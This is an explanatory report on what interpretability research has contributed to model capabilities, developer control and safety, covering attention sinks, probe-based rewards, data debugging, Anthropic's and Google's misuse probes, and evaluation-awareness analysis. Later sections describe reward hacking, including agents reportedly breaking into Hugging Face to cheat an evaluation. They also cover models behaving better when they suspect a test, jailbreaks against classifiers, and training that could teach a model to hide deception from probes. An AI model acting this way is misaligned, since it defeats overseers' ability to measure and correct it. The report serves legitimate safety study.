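StreamingLLM is a method for letting chatbots run indefinitely without running out of memory. It keeps the keys and values of the first four tokens and the most recent ones, and discards the rest. When researchers kept only the recent tokens, the models' output collapsed as soon as the first tokens were gone. With StreamingLLM, they ran models on up to 4 million tokens, as much as 22 times faster than by recomputing the recent text at each step. The model still can't use anything it has discarded.

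Sinks are closely related to outlier activations, which are far larger than the rest. In 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that a few such activations, often at the first token, cause attention to concentrate on those tokens. Outliers also make a model harder to compress. Suppose a developer saves memory by storing each activation as one of 256 evenly spaced levels. If the values run from −1 to 1, the levels are about 0.008 apart. If one value is 1,000, the scale has to run from −1,000 to 1,000, so the levels are about 8 apart and every ordinary value rounds to zero.

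One remedy is to give each head a way to attend to nothing. Ordinary attention turns the scores *s* into weights like this:

weight on token *j* = exp(*s*ⱼ) ÷ sum of exp(*s*) over all tokens

A sink term adds a learned number to the denominator of the fraction that sets each token's attention weight. With three tokens that all score 0, ordinary attention gives each a weight of 1/3. If the sink term is 27, each gets 1 ÷ (27 + 3), or 1/30, and the head adds very little to the output. OpenAI put a learned sink term in every attention head of gpt-oss, the open models it released in August 2025. Its documentation cites the research on attention sinks.

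Gates are another remedy for attention sinks. In 2025, researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team multiplied each head's output by a number between 0 and 1 computed from the input, so that the model could switch a head off. Quality and training stability improved, and the average share of attention going to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Alibaba used the gates in Qwen3-Next that September. The sinks explain part of the improvement, but they didn't clearly prompt the design, because the team had set out to learn what gates do in general. Kimi K3's attention layers also have gates, but that alone doesn't show that Moonshot took them from research on sinks.

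Research on massive activations is still relevant to hybrid models. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes spikes in the activations just before attention layers and plateaus between the spikes. It extends the analysis to 12 released hybrids with up to 397 billion parameters, including versions of Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-H.

Most of this research came from people who wanted models to run faster or compress better, and several groups were close to the same fix. In 2019, academics studying BERT, an early language model, suggested that its attention heads attend to a separator token when their usual function doesn't apply. By the summer of 2023, before StreamingLLM appeared, a blogger had proposed adding 1 to the denominator of the formula for attention weights, and researchers at Qualcomm had proposed gates that let a head add nothing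 to the model's computation. Even if any one of these groups had been absent, the fix would probably have arrived within months.

### Retrieval heads and smaller caches

Research on individual attention heads has also reduced the memory that models need to process long texts. In April 2024, Wenhao Wu and colleagues reported that fewer than 5% of the heads in the models they studied found and copied facts from a long text. When they disabled these retrieval heads, the models missed facts or made them up. Disabling random heads did much less damage.

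If only some heads need the whole text, the others don't need a full cache. DuoAttention, published that October by Xiao and another group of colleagues, keeps everything for the heads that retrieve distant information and only the sinks and recent tokens for the rest. For a text of 100,000 tokens, if a quarter of the heads keep every token and the others keep 260 each, the average is 0.25 × 100,000 + 0.75 × 260 = 25,195 tokens per head, about a quarter of the original cache.

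The measured savings in total memory were smaller. DuoAttention reduced it by a factor of up to 2.55 in models where every head has its own keys and values, and up to 1.67 in models where heads share them, which is now the more common arrangement. This makes the model more efficient but doesn't improve its answers. The link from finding to method is unusually clear, but developers seldom describe how they run their models, so it's hard to tell how many use the method. The potential savings are smaller in hybrid designs because they have fewer attention layers.

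### Have any of these advances lasted?

Christopher Potts, a professor of linguistics at Stanford, thinks critics underrate interpretability's contribution to capabilities. His *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) credits research on induction heads with leading to better state-space models, including H3. His other examples include extra "register" tokens that improved image models, and a 2013 method for visualising networks that helped its inventors build a leading image classifier. He also argues that sustained study of attention, including sinks and outliers, has led to many "fundamental improvements".

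Forum commenters had taken the opposite view in 2023 and 2024. One wrote under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* that people had credited interpretability with advances before, but that they knew of no real examples, especially none that had "persisted with scaling". The commenter cited the Bitter Lesson, Rich Sutton's argument that simple methods given more computing power eventually beat methods with human knowledge built in. When someone asked which additions to neural networks had nonetheless lasted, a reply listed skip connections, better ways of encoding each token's position, and layer normalisation, which rescales activations.

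The table below lists each case in this section with the strongest grade the evidence supports. Only the findings in the first three rows came from safety-motivated research.

| Finding and use | Grade | Why it isn't higher |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads in H3 and Hyena | Motivated | Developers of leading chatbots never adopted either layer as published |
| Induction heads in Evo 2, through Hyena | Adopted, at one remove | Other designs for long sequences were available |
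| Induction heads in Nemotron 3 and Kimi K3 | Motivated, at several removes | Much of the design has older or separate origins |
| Attention sinks in gpt-oss | Adopted | Several groups had similar ideas |
| Gates in Qwen3-Next | Adopted | The gates weren't designed mainly to remove sinks |
| Retrieval heads in DuoAttention | Motivated | Use by large developers is unclear |

The commenter's claim doesn't hold for the models of 2025 and 2026, though it was reasonable when H3 had reached 2.7 billion parameters and Hyena less than 1 billion. Widely used open models now include sink terms, and more efficient replacements for most attention layers work at trillions of parameters. In July 2026, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3 a score of 57 on its index of model ability, three points below the leader, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol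 and Fable 5*. The score doesn't isolate the effect of K3's Kimi Delta Attention, because the model also has an enormous number of parameters and other new components, but it does show that such designs can work in large models.

The weaker claim that no leading model clearly depends on a discovery from mechanistic interpretability still holds. The induction head paper was one of many influences on Mamba, which was one of several on Kimi Delta Attention. Researchers had been working on state-space models since at least 2020, and on hybrids before H3. They all wanted models to handle longer texts at lower cost, which was reason enough to continue. If Anthropic had never published its work on induction heads, models like K3 would probably have arrived at about the same time, perhaps a few months later.

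Potts reaches a more favourable verdict partly because he defines interpretability broadly, counting "free-form, ad hoc analyses" of networks along with more structured methods. He is right on that definition, but almost any improvement in architecture would then count as a result of interpretability, because engineers rarely change a network without first studying what goes wrong in it. The definition makes sense for defending the study of networks in general, but it is too broad for working out what safety funding has contributed, since the people who studied attention sinks, retrieval heads and position encodings mostly had aims other than safety.

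Even advances that have lasted may eventually be dropped. Potts uses position encodings as an example of analysis that scaled, because better ones helped models handle today's long texts. But Raschka points out in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that K3 has no explicit position encodings, which he believes is a first for a frontier model.

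## Does using interpretability in training give developers better control of models?

Steering changes a model's behaviour only while it is applied, and it often makes the answers worse. Several developers have therefore used the same tools in training, which can produce lasting changes. Their published results show better control over some behaviours, including how a model handles its own false claims. The capability gains are smaller, and most of the measurements come from the people who built the tools.

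### Turning a probe into a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This works well for maths and programming, where a computer can check an answer easily. Checking a long answer about contract law for false claims takes far more work, because a person or another model has to look up each claim.

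In *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire researchers Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried using a model's own activations as the grader. They had Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, answer about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, then picked out the factual claims and looked them up on the web.

The researchers used Gemini's verdicts to train two probes on Gemma's activations. One finds where each claim begins and ends, and the other estimates the probability that the claim is false. If the estimate is high enough, the system opens a separate conversation in which Gemma must maintain, retract or correct the claim.

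Two more probes grade what Gemma does next. One estimates the probability that a retraction properly withdraws the error, the other that a correction replaces it with something true. The original Gemma also scores the text for legibility and for staying on topic, and the system multiplies the scores:

reward = probe score × legibility × relevance

Suppose a garbled correction scores 0.9 on the probe, 0.3 for legibility and 1 for relevance. Multiplying these gives a reward of 0.27, which is less than the 0.6 for a readable correction that scores 0.6 on the probe and 1 on the other two. If the probe score were the only reward, training could favour gibberish that happened to score well on it.

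Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the researchers also adjusted the rewards to aim for six corrections to every four retractions. They then trained Gemma for 360 steps. They ran the reward probes only on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed text from the model being trained.

### How much of the improvement comes from training?

When Goodfire announced its Series B, it claimed to have cut a language model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) "by half". The paper reports a reduction of 58% compared with the original Gemma. But this figure is for the trained model running with its probes, which pick the best of 32 attempts at handling each flagged claim.

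Suppose the original Gemma makes 100 false claims. The trained model makes 90 on its own. If the system inserts corrections and retractions while the model writes, the rest of the answer contains fewer errors, and the total falls to 55. The insertions also resolve 13 of those errors, net of any they introduce, which leaves 42.

A developer who used the trained model without the probes would therefore get a 10% reduction. The untrained model, with the probes and inserted corrections, achieved a reduction of about 31%, so roughly half of the improvement was available without reinforcement learning.

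The probes caught only 56 of every 100 false claims the trained model made. Of those, the system corrected about 12, properly retracted 20 and mishandled 24. Most of its successes were therefore retractions, which reflect greater caution rather than greater capability. With corrections inserted, the model also made about 7% fewer claims per answer, another sign of caution. The 10% reduction from training alone is more likely to be a capability gain, because the trained model made about as many claims as before and fewer of them were false.

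Training did little visible harm to Gemma's other abilities. On ten standard benchmarks, the largest change was a drop from 69.2 to 67.2 on the general knowledge test MMLU, and the other scores changed by a point or less. These tests may have missed some damage, because the original Gemma scored only 23.3 in the researchers' set-up on a mathematics benchmark where Google reports 83.8. In a separate comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini rated the trained model's answer better 50.9% of the time, which suggests the writing was about as good as before.

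The best evidence that interpretability helped comes from an experiment on the untrained model. The researchers had Gemma write 256 responses to each flagged claim, then picked the best one using either the probes or Gemma's written grades of its own responses. The probes' choices were right nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations evidently contain information about its mistakes that is missing from its written grades.

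The probes are also cheap. Using them to score the first 300 steps of training cost about $3,800 in computing, whereas Prasad and colleagues estimate that having Gemini check everything would have cost $344,000. A developer that could afford the Gemini checks wouldn't need the probes, so the probes' main contribution to training may be the lower cost.

All of these figures come from Goodfire, and Gemini provided both the training labels and the final grades. If Gemini made the same mistake about a claim both times, a probe that had learned the mistake would be graded as correct. The researchers did audit samples by hand. They also report that repeated insertions occasionally made Gemma's answers incoherent.

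The method gives a developer more control, including over how readily the system challenges a claim and how often it tries to correct one. The experiment doesn't show that the method improves safety, because it measured factual errors and not harm to people.

### Steering a model while it learns

Fine-tuning a model for one purpose can cause unwanted changes in its character, such as making it flatter its users. Anthropic's persona vectors, published in 2025, are a way to prevent this. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers can extract one automatically from just a written description of the trait.

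A developer can use the vector to watch for a trait or to steer against it after fine-tuning. Less intuitively, a developer can steer towards the unwanted trait during fine-tuning to keep the model from learning it. Suppose the training examples flatter the user at level 3 on an invented scale, and the model starts at level 1. Ordinary fine-tuning would raise the model's own level by 2. If steering adds those 2 levels instead, the model already matches the examples, so fine-tuning doesn't raise its own level. When the developer removes the steering, the model returns to level 1. Because the model then runs without steering, this also avoids the damage that steering does to answers.

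Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) tested a similar method on Llama 3.1 8B in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They rewrote the answers for 5% of the training prompts to show an unwanted trait, such as overconfidence, excessive cheerfulness or frequent mentions of goblins. After training on the goblin version, the model mentioned goblins in about half its answers to a standard set of test questions. Steering during training substantially reduced the traits, though the effect varied by trait.

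A written instruction can have the same effect. In "inoculation prompting", the developer adds a prompt that asks for the unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards. The prompt can then account for the trait, so training is less likely to make it part of the model's general behavior. This also worked on the planted traits. But when Bhalla and colleagues tried to restore a model's refusals of harmful requests, they couldn't get consistent improvements from inoculation prompting and dropped it. Prompting therefore doesn't clearly outperform steering during training, although it did in finished models.

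Using interpretability in training mainly improves developers' control of models. Keeping flattery out of a model could make it safer if users would otherwise rely on bad advice, but a developer can also apply the same method in reverse to make a model flatter more.

### Finding problems in the data

To prevent a trait this way, a developer must know about it beforehand. In June 2026, Goodfire published predictive data debugging, a method for discovering what a model will learn from a dataset before anyone trains on it. Barez and colleagues describe a wider research programme, "interpretability across time", which aims to predict how a model will turn out early enough to intervene.

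Goodfire mostly studied Dolci, a collection of about 260,000 pairs of answers used to train the open Olmo models. Each pair has a preferred answer and a rejected one, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to favour the preferred kind. The pairs don't record why one answer was preferred, so if the preferred answers tend to have more emojis, the model may learn to use more emojis.

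To find what else a model might learn from the pairs, Bhalla and colleagues ran them through Llama and used a sparse autoencoder to record which features were active in each answer. They grouped features that tend to activate together and sorted the pairs by topic. Within each topic, they tested which groups of features were more active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, compared with the rest of the dataset. Another language model then described each group of features. For example, the method might show that preferred answers to physics questions contain more praise for the user.

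They then trained the model and compared its features before and after. Predictions that started from groups of features and covered the whole dataset explained about 90% of the variation in how much each group changed, while those that started from particular kinds of prompt explained 58%. Some of the prompt groups contain only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs, which is often too few to change the model noticeably. Both tests used prompts from Dolci, so they don't show how well the predictions hold for very different prompts.

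The method found several things that Dolci's makers presumably didn't intend to teach. Some preferred answers complied with harmful requests presented as fiction. Others flattered people who had sent nonsensical theories of physics. Others gave links to help on sensitive subjects, and the trained model later invented web addresses. The method also found a group of stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

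Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* says that looking at the data this way has an advantage over asking another language model to read it, because that model has to guess what the model being trained will learn from an example. Outsiders can check much of this work. Ai2, the institute that makes Olmo, says its open training pipeline let Goodfire change one component at a time and compare the result with the official models.

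### Correcting what the data teaches

Once a developer knows what to change, one option is to filter the data. Another is to adjust the reward. In the standard theory of this kind of training, the best possible trained model satisfies

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

where β sets how close the model must stay to the original. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, the one with emojis has a reward 1 higher, and β is 0.5. After training, the emoji answer is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. If an emoji feature accounts for 0.8 of the difference, subtracting it leaves 0.2, and the ratio falls to exp(0.4), or about 1.5. Researchers call this reward shaping, and they can choose how much to subtract or reverse the sign to encourage a concept.

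Reward shaping succeeded most clearly at strengthening safeguards. Ordinary training on preference pairs had raised scores on general tests but made the models more willing to answer harmful requests. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. It also kept much of the improvement in general ability. This gives developers more control and plausibly improves safety, since the models became harder to misuse in tests.

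The method worked less well on narrower problems. The researchers tried several fixes for physics flattery, strange fiction, invented links and recognising which benchmark a question came from, and reported the best. Only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable, and it was only partial. They used a text search to remove examples of strange fiction, but training still strengthened the behaviour. They found many more such stories in an earlier stage of Olmo's training data, and suspect that the remaining preference pairs amplified what the model had learned there.

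Some concepts are also hard to separate. When the researchers tried to reduce only bold text or only emojis, the model often used less of the other formatting too. Sparse autoencoder features were more precise than ordinary probes but reduced formatting less overall. Encouraging a trait was easier. The researchers could make the model as playful as they liked, but its scores on general tests fell roughly in proportion to the strength of the reward.

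This makes the method's practical value harder to judge. Existing safety tests would have caught the weaker safeguards after training, so predicting them mostly saved time. The method's more distinctive contribution is finding problems that nobody is likely to have a test for, such as flattery about imaginary physics, but the available fixes worked worst on those problems.

### Alibaba's toolkit for Qwen

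Model developers have also built their own interpretability toolkits. Google DeepMind released one for Gemma 2 in 2024. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) said they hoped it would make ambitious safety and interpretability research easier. The toolkit from Alibaba's Qwen team has a more commercial purpose. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents sparse autoencoders for seven Qwen models as "development tools", with experiments on steering, testing and training.

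In one experiment, researchers used features to stop models from slipping into the wrong language. A feature for Chinese becomes more active in the tokens just before an English answer switches to Chinese. The researchers fine-tuned models with a penalty that applied whenever such a feature rose above its usual level. In the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, this cut unwanted switches to Chinese from 0.81% of answers to 0.22%, compared with 0.53% for another penalty that didn't use features. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the rate fell from 0.96% to 0.66%, only slightly lower than the 0.70% achieved with the other penalty. On tests of other abilities, some scores rose and others fell.

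A second experiment aimed to stop models from repeating themselves endlessly. The team first tried steering models towards better answers to use in training, but steering couldn't produce correct reasoning over several steps and made the text less fluent. They then steered one of the model's answers to each question into endless repetition and penalised it through reinforcement learning. Damage from steering no longer mattered, because the model was learning to avoid that answer.

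Repetition fell much faster than with ordinary reinforcement learning in all three models tested. The largest, with 30 billion parameters, also improved from 76.6% to 82.4% on school mathematics in several languages, compared with 77.6% after ordinary training. Its score for following instructions fell slightly. The team doesn't claim a general gain in ability, but a model that finishes its answers is more useful, so this is arguably an improvement in capability as well as control.

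In the third experiment, the team looked for safety-related features that its training examples rarely activated, then generated new examples to activate them. The table compares the results with those from other training sets.

| Safety examples used in training | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 existing | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
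| 4,000 existing, 4,000 generated without features | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 generated from features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 existing | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

A model trained on a set of 8,000 examples put together using features was nearly as accurate as one trained on 120,000 examples. Accuracy here is the average of how often the model resists harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, and the whole gain came from answering harmless ones. The model let through slightly more harmful requests than models trained on either of the other sets of 8,000. Customers would like this model better, but the result is not evidence that it is safer.

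These experiments used fairly small models and don't establish that Alibaba trains its flagship models this way. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the toolkit's Qwen3 autoencoders cover base models, while products normally use models trained further to follow instructions. People can also use access to an open-weight model's internals to weaken its safeguards, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability research doesn't yet offer enough protection against misuse.

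### McGrath's case for intentional design

In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026), Goodfire's chief scientist, McGrath, proposes going much further than fixing one behaviour at a time. Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again, which he compares to steering a bus by looking in a fogged-up mirror. He wants them to see what each example is about to teach the model and decide which parts it should learn.

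His example is a text that solves maths problems in the style of a pirate. Training on many such texts would make the model better at maths, but it would also make it talk like a pirate. To separate the lessons, Goodfire measures how strongly each training step pushes on each feature:

push on a feature = feature strength × (feature direction · change that training favours)

In an invented layer, "maths" is the direction (1, 0) at strength 2 and "pirate" is (0, 1) at strength 3. Suppose training on one example favours moving the activations by (0.5, 0.4). The push on "maths" is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, and the push on "pirate" is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, so the example teaches the pirate accent more than the maths.

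McGrath says developers can't prevent pirate talk by deleting the pirate part of each update, because if the data still rewards pirate talk, the model learns another way to represent it. He concludes that developers should change what the data rewards instead of blocking the model from learning it, a principle he calls "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation is the procedure that works out how each parameter should change). Steering towards an unwanted trait during training follows this principle, because it removes the need to learn the trait.

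McGrath argues that this could let people train models with written feedback. A comment such as "stop talking like a pirate" contains far more information than a score, and feature labels could connect it to the right parts of the model. He also thinks a language model could use a written set of principles to select what the new model should learn from each training example, so developers would no longer have to anticipate everything their data might teach by accident.

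He acknowledges that this is a long way off. Current techniques shape fairly simple behaviours, and features may change meaning during training, which would leave their labels out of date. His pirate example also has easier solutions, such as generating maths answers without the accent. The experiments on formatting and physics flattery suggest that many lessons will be harder to separate than maths and pirate talk. If the method worked as he hopes, it would give developers much finer control over capabilities as well as values.

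### Does training on a signal ruin it for oversight?

Suppose a developer trains a model until a probe that detects deception stops responding. The model may have become honest, or it may now represent deception in a form the probe can't detect. The probe's reading is the same in both cases. The second outcome could be worse than not training against the probe at all, because the model still deceives people and the probe no longer detects it.

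McGrath accepts that simple versions of training against a probe fail in this way, but his first reply is that the design of the training matters. In the hallucination work, the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model could raise its reward only by writing different text, not by changing how it represented false claims internally. It might still have found text that scored well without being true, but checks of the claims with Gemini showed that errors did fall.

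The reward probes also kept working on the new model. When Prasad and colleagues used them to pick the best of 32 responses, the success rates were essentially the same whether the probes read the frozen copy or the trained model. The probes that flag doubtful claims still worked too, and 85% of the claims they flagged were false. The second result is weaker evidence because training never rewarded the model for anything those probes measured. The researchers say more training could plausibly change the outcome.

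In later work from Goodfire, Bhalla and colleagues tried to strengthen refusals by steering on the preferred answers during training. After training, the steering direction had less effect on the model, and calculating a new direction from the trained model recovered only part of the effect. The dataset rewarded the opposite behaviour, and the researchers suggest that the model learned to work around the steering. Steering on the rejected answers worked better and kept the direction more usable. These results fit McGrath's claim that a good design can avoid the problem, but they also show that even specialists can damage a tool unintentionally.

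Hallucinations are also an easier case than deception. Gemini could look up a claim about history to check whether the probe was right. Developers have no comparable source for checking whether a model is hiding its intentions, so a probe for deception could fail without anyone noticing.

Even if every individual probe still worked after training, using interpretability tools in training would make them less trustworthy as tests. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei proposed treating interpretability like a test set, the questions that developers keep out of training so that they can measure a model honestly. Using the same tools in training would be like letting a student practise on the exam. McGrath calls this "a real tension" and suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing. This division has practical appeal because training tools must use little enough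 compute to run constantly, while tests before a model's release can be slow and thorough.

However, the two sets of tools would have to fail in different ways. McGrath acknowledges that the most successful methods so far share the same basic assumption about how models represent concepts. If a model came to represent a concept in a way that one method couldn't detect, the others might miss it too. He puts more hope in AI agents that investigate models, and in models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, but says that all these solutions are still hypothetical and would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a frontier model.

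Researchers could start by planting a trait in a model, training it away with one tool, and checking with another whether it is gone. The goblin experiment covered the first two steps, and it was easy to score because anyone can see whether an answer mentions goblins. Testing whether the tools work for oversight would require a planted trait that the model can hide.

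## What has the same research returned for safety?

The best-supported safety benefit of interpretability research so far is the use of probes to detect dangerous requests using little compute. Anthropic and Google both run probes on models that the public uses, and both published details in January 2026. Developers can build a probe without understanding a model's mechanisms. Research that tries to explain those mechanisms has mostly produced demonstrations, plus some tools for testing models before release.

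### Anthropic's probes for weapons questions

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Jailbreaks can defeat that training, so the company also uses separate programs called Constitutional Classifiers to check the conversations. According to Anthropic, the first version added 23.7% to computing costs and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

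The newer system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how it works. A linear probe reads Claude's activations during every exchange. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier made from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the conversation too, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

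The probe takes almost no extra compute to run because Claude has already computed the activations. For Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

Training the probe was harder, because each label covers a whole exchange. A conversation about chemistry might be harmless for 500 tokens and dangerous only at the end, yet the training data marks all of it as harmful. The researchers dealt with this by giving more weight to tokens where the probe's own score was high:

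weight of a token = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all tokens

Suppose the probe gives three tokens in a harmful exchange the scores −3, −3 and 2. The last token gets almost 99% of the weight, so training barely penalizes the probe for treating the first two as harmless. If the same scores came from a harmless exchange, the last one would be a false alarm, and because it carries almost all the weight, training would correct it. The researchers also averaged scores over 16 tokens, which keeps a single odd token from setting off the alarm.

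To test their systems, the researchers had people look for a single method of attack that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if more than five of the answers had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's. The table gives costs relative to the older design in the top row.

| System | Cost | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real requests refused |
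|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The saving is easy to measure, and it is large if the first version is a fair starting point. That version added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude, and the new system adds less than 1%. The gain in security over the two-classifier design is much less certain. At that design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 1.7 vulnerabilities, so finding only one could easily be luck.

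No attack on the probe system got all eight answers at the required level of detail. The same was true of the two-classifier design during its official test, but experts outside the bounty programme later broke that design with substantial effort and automated tools.

The refusal rate for the probe system comes from a month-long trial on real traffic that began in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged one request in 2,000. Cheaper checks and fewer refusals also make Claude more attractive to customers.

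Reading activations may also catch harmful content that reading text misses. When the researchers replayed about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe alone missed about 1.4% of the harmful ones. It almost matched the Haiku classifier but flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers, because the probe made different mistakes from the classifier.

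### Google's probes for cyberattacks

Google's probes are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to tell apart from requests for help with ordinary security work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested several probe designs on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Their main difficulty was long prompts. A user can paste in a million tokens of code containing one harmful request, and a basic probe averages its scores over every token. Suppose a prompt has 10 harmful tokens that score 6 each and 990 harmless ones that score −1 each. The average is −0.93, so the probe classifies the prompt as harmless.

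The design the researchers chose for further tests computes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest, which is 6 in the example. But a long prompt has many windows, and each one could cause a false alarm. One of the designs that relied on maximum scores flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

The table compares the chosen probe with a basic one and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the prompts and judged them in writing.

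| Error | Basic probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
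| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The chosen probe's weighted average of these errors was 2.6%, close to Gemini's 2.0%, and the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. It was about twice as likely to miss an attack spread over several turns or disguised as a story.

Even a low rate of false alarms matters when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 in every million requests are attacks. A probe that misses 8.6% of attacks and flags 0.7% of everything else would flag about 9 attacks and 7,000 harmless requests, so a developer that refused every flagged request would mostly be refusing innocent people. Kramár and colleagues therefore gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks, and they recommend sending uncertain cases to a language model. Sending 8% of the prompts to Gemini produced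 fewer errors than using the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of error were wide.

These findings informed probes that now run in public versions of Gemini. The error rates come from the study's own test prompts, so the live system may do better or worse. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, so the probes probably work better against casual misuse than against determined attackers.

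### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

In March 2025, the Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope published negative results on sparse autoencoders. The team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts missing from the training examples. Ordinary linear probes did better than probes built on autoencoder features. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The team cut back its basic research on autoencoders but kept them as one tool among several.

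One likely reason for the result is that an autoencoder discards information. A probe trained on its features can use only the information that remains, whereas a probe trained on the raw activations can use any direction in them. If no feature represents harmful intent, the first probe has to combine other features to detect it. Using an autoencoder adds little when the researcher already knows what to look for and has labelled examples.

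Others had similar trouble. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams got different features from the same model. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to anything awe-inspiring, or to unrelated text. Using features for practical tasks, such as detecting lies, generally worked no better than simpler methods.

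*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), from OpenAI, compares other monitoring methods against a linear probe baseline. One of these methods describes the monitoring task to the model in a prompt, then applies a probe to the resulting activations.

In December 2025, the DeepMind team, led by Neel Nanda, announced that it was shifting its main aim from reverse-engineering whole models to what it called pragmatic interpretability. Researchers would choose a problem that matters for safety and a measurable test of progress, then try the simplest method that might work, using complicated methods only where simple ones failed. The Gemini probes, which Nanda helped to develop, fit this approach well.

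Autoencoders are still useful when nobody knows what to look for, as when Goodfire searched training data for unintended lessons. Ai2 describes that work as tracing unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples. Goodfire trained both ordinary activation probes and probes built on autoencoder features for Rakuten's detector of personal information.

### Looking inside a model before release

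A system card is a report that a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's system cards now include analysis of activations. The September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows why this analysis can matter.

During safety tests, Claude sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so it might have behaved well because it thought it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found directions in its activations that represented this suspicion and used steering to weaken them. When they repeated the tests, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

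Prompting can't easily replace steering here, because telling a model that it isn't being tested may make it more suspicious. The damage steering usually does to a model's answers matters less, since no customer sees them. But a damaged model might misbehave only because it is confused, so researchers need to compare the result with that of equally strong steering in unrelated directions.

Researchers can't measure an error rate for this kind of analysis, as they can for a misuse probe, because nobody knows what a model would do if it didn't detect that it was being observed. The analysis is better evidence than the model's own statements about its behaviour, but weaker than test results from a monitor run on thousands of labelled attacks. It also takes more skilled labour than running a probe, although developers need to do it only once per model.

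Anthropic has continued the practice. The Astral Codex Ten guide to interpretability techniques is loosely based on another writer's list, which follows the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Goodfire's monitors for cheating

Models sometimes score well on a task without doing it properly, which is known as reward hacking. They may look up the answers, exploit a bug or manipulate the program that grades them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to learn how to cheat on an evaluation.

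Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) describes probes for detecting reward hacking. The researchers found a direction for cheating by comparing the model's average activations on simple code examples with and without it. To check what the direction represented, they searched internet text for passages that activated it strongly. One was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another described an image program that hid information it would need later. Neither resembles the code examples, so the direction seems to represent something broader than a style of programming.

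Goodfire tested three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three sets of tasks. It found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts, depending on the model and the tasks. Goodfire describes reward hacking broadly, however. Its examples include copying a solution from memory, but also recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, both of which a model can do while still solving the problem honestly.

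Such high rates also make some measures of accuracy misleading. If a model cheats in 90% of its attempts, a monitor that flags everything will be right 90% of the time. A developer deciding whether to use the probes needs to know how often they flag honest attempts.

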